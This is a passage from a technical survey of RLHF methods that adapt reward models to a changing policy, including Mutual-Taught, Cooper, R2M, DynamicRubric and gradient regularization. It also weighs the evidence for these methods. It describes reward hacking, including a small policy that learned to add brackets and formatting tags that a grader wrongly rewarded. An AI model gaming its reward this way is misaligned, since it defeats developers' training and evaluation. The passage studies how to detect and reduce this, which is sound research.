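| DynamicRubric | Ranked lists and differences between current outputs | No | 67.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 58.5%, fixed rubrics |

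The only one of these methods that computes a hypergradient is also the oldest. Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, wanted a reward model that would train good policies on topics for which no comparisons exist. In the inner loop, the policy imitates example answers, giving more weight to those with high rewards:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\omega_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_t}(y_t\mid x_t),\qquad \omega_t=e^{r_\phi(x_t,y_t)/\beta}$$

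Differentiating this update shows how the reward parameters affect the policy after each step:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\phi}=\Big(I+\alpha\,\omega_t\,\nabla^2_{\theta}\log\pi_{\theta_t}\Big)\frac{d\theta_t}{d\phi}+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\omega_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_t}\big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big)^{\top}$$

The last term is the immediate effect of giving the current example more weight, and the bracket carries forward the effects of earlier steps. Repeating this over 50 to 200 steps gives the hypergradient without inverting a Hessian. The outer loop then changes the reward model so that the trained policy is more likely to give the preferred answer in each comparison than the rejected one.

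Jia tested the method on 18 topics from Reddit, using an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with answers Reddit users had preferred. The 67% and 60% in the table are averages over six groups of held-out topics. The PPO baseline trains both the reward model and the policy differently, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the hypergradient. A fairer baseline would use the same weighted imitation with an ordinary reward model. The comparisons used to train the reward model also never include the policy's own outputs. The reward model accounts for how the policy will train, but nobody checks its scores on the responses that training produces.

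*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generates new comparisons without any labeller. The method trains the policy on the current reward model, then trains the reward model to prefer the new policy's response to the old one's. This works if the policy has improved. In the example with C, the new response would be C and the old one A or B in 86% of pairs, so the refit would push C's score still higher. The method discards a pair only when the old reward model strongly prefers the older response, so it would keep these pairs. Choosing the best policy checkpoint doesn't help either, because the choice is based on the same reward model.

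The 54.1% win rate is for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started at 23.1%. Its reward model also matched GPT-4o on RewardBench. But Shi and colleagues' policy already led iterated DPO by 38.4% to 33.6% after its first round, before the reward model had changed. Something else, perhaps the choice of checkpoint, must explain that lead and may explain part of the final one.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) avoids self-confirmation by using mathematics problems with known answers. It reports that a rule-based checker rarely accepts wrong solutions but often rejects correct ones written in an unexpected format. On a set of test problems, 345 of the 360 solutions the checker accepted were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions. At every training step, *Cooper* therefore takes one of the policy's solutions that the checker accepts and has another language model turn it into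 a wrong one. The reward model trains on this pair while it also scores the policy.

These labels are reliable, but the corrupted solutions don't come from the policy. If the policy produces a wrong answer that the reward model scores highly, that answer never appears as the loser in a comparison. Cooper may still train the reward model to give it a low score if the corrupted solutions are similar enough to it. Hong and colleagues report that Cooper reduced reward hacking, but it raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by only 0.54%.

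R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy predicts its next word. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds a small attention module that combines these states with the reward model's own representation of the response. After each policy update, training updates only this module and the final scoring layer. Each training pair consists of the responses with the highest and lowest current scores, so the preference labels come from the reward model itself. Another loss term widens the differences between scores and, like the label term in SAIL, makes the model more confident in its existing ranking, whether right or wrong.

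Controls by Huang and colleagues show that the policy's hidden states contribute to R2M's gains. For Llama-3-8B trained with GRPO, the length-corrected win rate was 29.5% with a frozen reward model, 32.0% when only the scoring layer was updated, and 35.6% with full R2M. On a summarization task, updating only the scoring layer lowered the win rate from 75.2% to 67.0%, while R2M raised it to 81.0%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. These gains required no new human labels, but the experiments tested only whether access to the policy's internal state helps, not whether anticipating its next update does.

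DynamicRubric scores responses with a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no questions. One model sees several of the policy's responses and writes questions that separate them, and another model answers the questions for each response. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) gives a bilevel problem for round $t$:

$$\max_\theta\;J(\theta,\phi_t^*)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \phi_t^*\in\arg\max_\phi\;E(\phi;\theta_{t-1})$$

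Here $\phi$ are the parameters of the model that writes the questions, and $E$ is its training objective. The evaluator depends on the previous policy, $\theta_{t-1}$, which is fixed before the new policy starts training. Changing $\theta$ therefore does not affect $\phi_t^*$, so the steering term is zero and the procedure amounts to retraining the evaluator and the policy in turn.

The question writer receives a reward for each question in proportion to $\bar v(1-\bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the share of responses that get a yes. The reward is highest when a question splits the responses evenly, but it doesn't depend on which half is better. That information comes from a collection of ranked responses. Average accuracy over six evaluation benchmarks was 58.1% with both the splitting reward and the ranked responses, 56.9% without the ranked responses, and 52.7% without the splitting reward.

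The study also tests whether fresh outputs matter by continuing to train the question writer, after one round, on responses from either the original policy or the updated one. Responses from the updated policy gave better results, and continuing with the old ones sometimes made the evaluator worse. The policy trained with the updated evaluator also outperformed the one trained with its predecessor on all four writing and chat benchmarks. But the updated evaluator had also trained for longer. Using the evaluator that continued on old responses as the baseline would have separated the effect of fresh responses from that of extra training.

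### A remedy that leaves the reward model alone

Developers can also keep the reward model fixed and steer the policy away from places where it is likely to be wrong. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a slight change to a response greatly changes its score. If true quality changes gradually, such peaks must be errors. They therefore penalize the size of the policy gradient:

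$$\max_\theta\;J(\theta,\phi)-\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\phi)\big\|^2$$

This biases training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy's parameters don't affect its score much. To estimate the penalty's effect, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again. In one experiment, this increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

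The theory makes the link to reward-model error explicit. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most $d$, but the reward model's scores differ by more than $K$, where $K>d$. If a share $p$ of the policy's pairs are like this, the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\,p\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(d)\big)^2$$

With $K=3$, $d=0.5$ and $p=0.1$, the excess is at least 0.022. The rest of the argument relies on a policy's outputs varying continuously, but text is discrete.

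The penalty did well in practice. On a chat task, Ackermann and colleagues tuned each kind of regularization separately and measured the win rate against reference answers:

| Qwen2.5 model | Before RLHF | No regularization | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
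| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

The difference was larger when a language model graded solutions to school mathematics problems. Without regularization, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to add brackets and formatting tags that the grader wrongly rewarded, and it solved only 20.7% of the test problems. A KL penalty raised this to 24.2%, and the gradient penalty raised it to 41.0%. The gradient grew as the hacking began, so developers could also use it as a warning sign.

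But a reward model can be wrong over a wide, flat region. If a worthless response like C scores highly in many wordings, small changes to the policy won't lower the score, and the penalty could even favour the response. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not observe it.

Results from resets, which periodically make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, also cast doubt on whether reweighting was the main cause of the gains in 2025. The studies of resets and reweighting both trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same summarization task, with the same gold model. Resets alone raised GRPO's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% without any change to the reward model, while the full reweighting method reached 73.6%. The two results aren't directly comparable because the algorithms and lengths of training differed, but a study that combines refitting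 with a new KL reference needs to test each change separately.

### Has anyone isolated anticipation?

Measuring what anticipation adds to fresh data would require two methods that receive the same number of labels on their own current outputs and refit their reward models equally often, with the response or steering term included in only one. Wolf and colleagues varied nearly everything in the loop except this term. The DynamicRubric experiments compare fresh outputs with old ones, and Jia's experiments use no labels on the policy's outputs. The original tests of SAIL and the control experiments by Yang and colleagues don't isolate the term either.

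The closest test is Gauthier and colleagues' comparison of lookahead FPO with standard iterated RLHF on a language model, because both methods used the same number of fresh labels and differed only in the correction. Lookahead FPO led narrowly, and each method was trained only once, so the comparison is weak evidence that the correction helps slightly.

A stronger test would use the form of iterated RLHF that worked best for Wolf and colleagues as its baseline, which pools comparisons and restarts from the reference policy in each round. None of the bilevel studies of language models described here does this. Most of the improvement in Wolf and colleagues' experiments came within three rounds, so anticipating how the policy will change might mainly reduce the number of labels needed in those early rounds. Comparing only final scores would miss that benefit.
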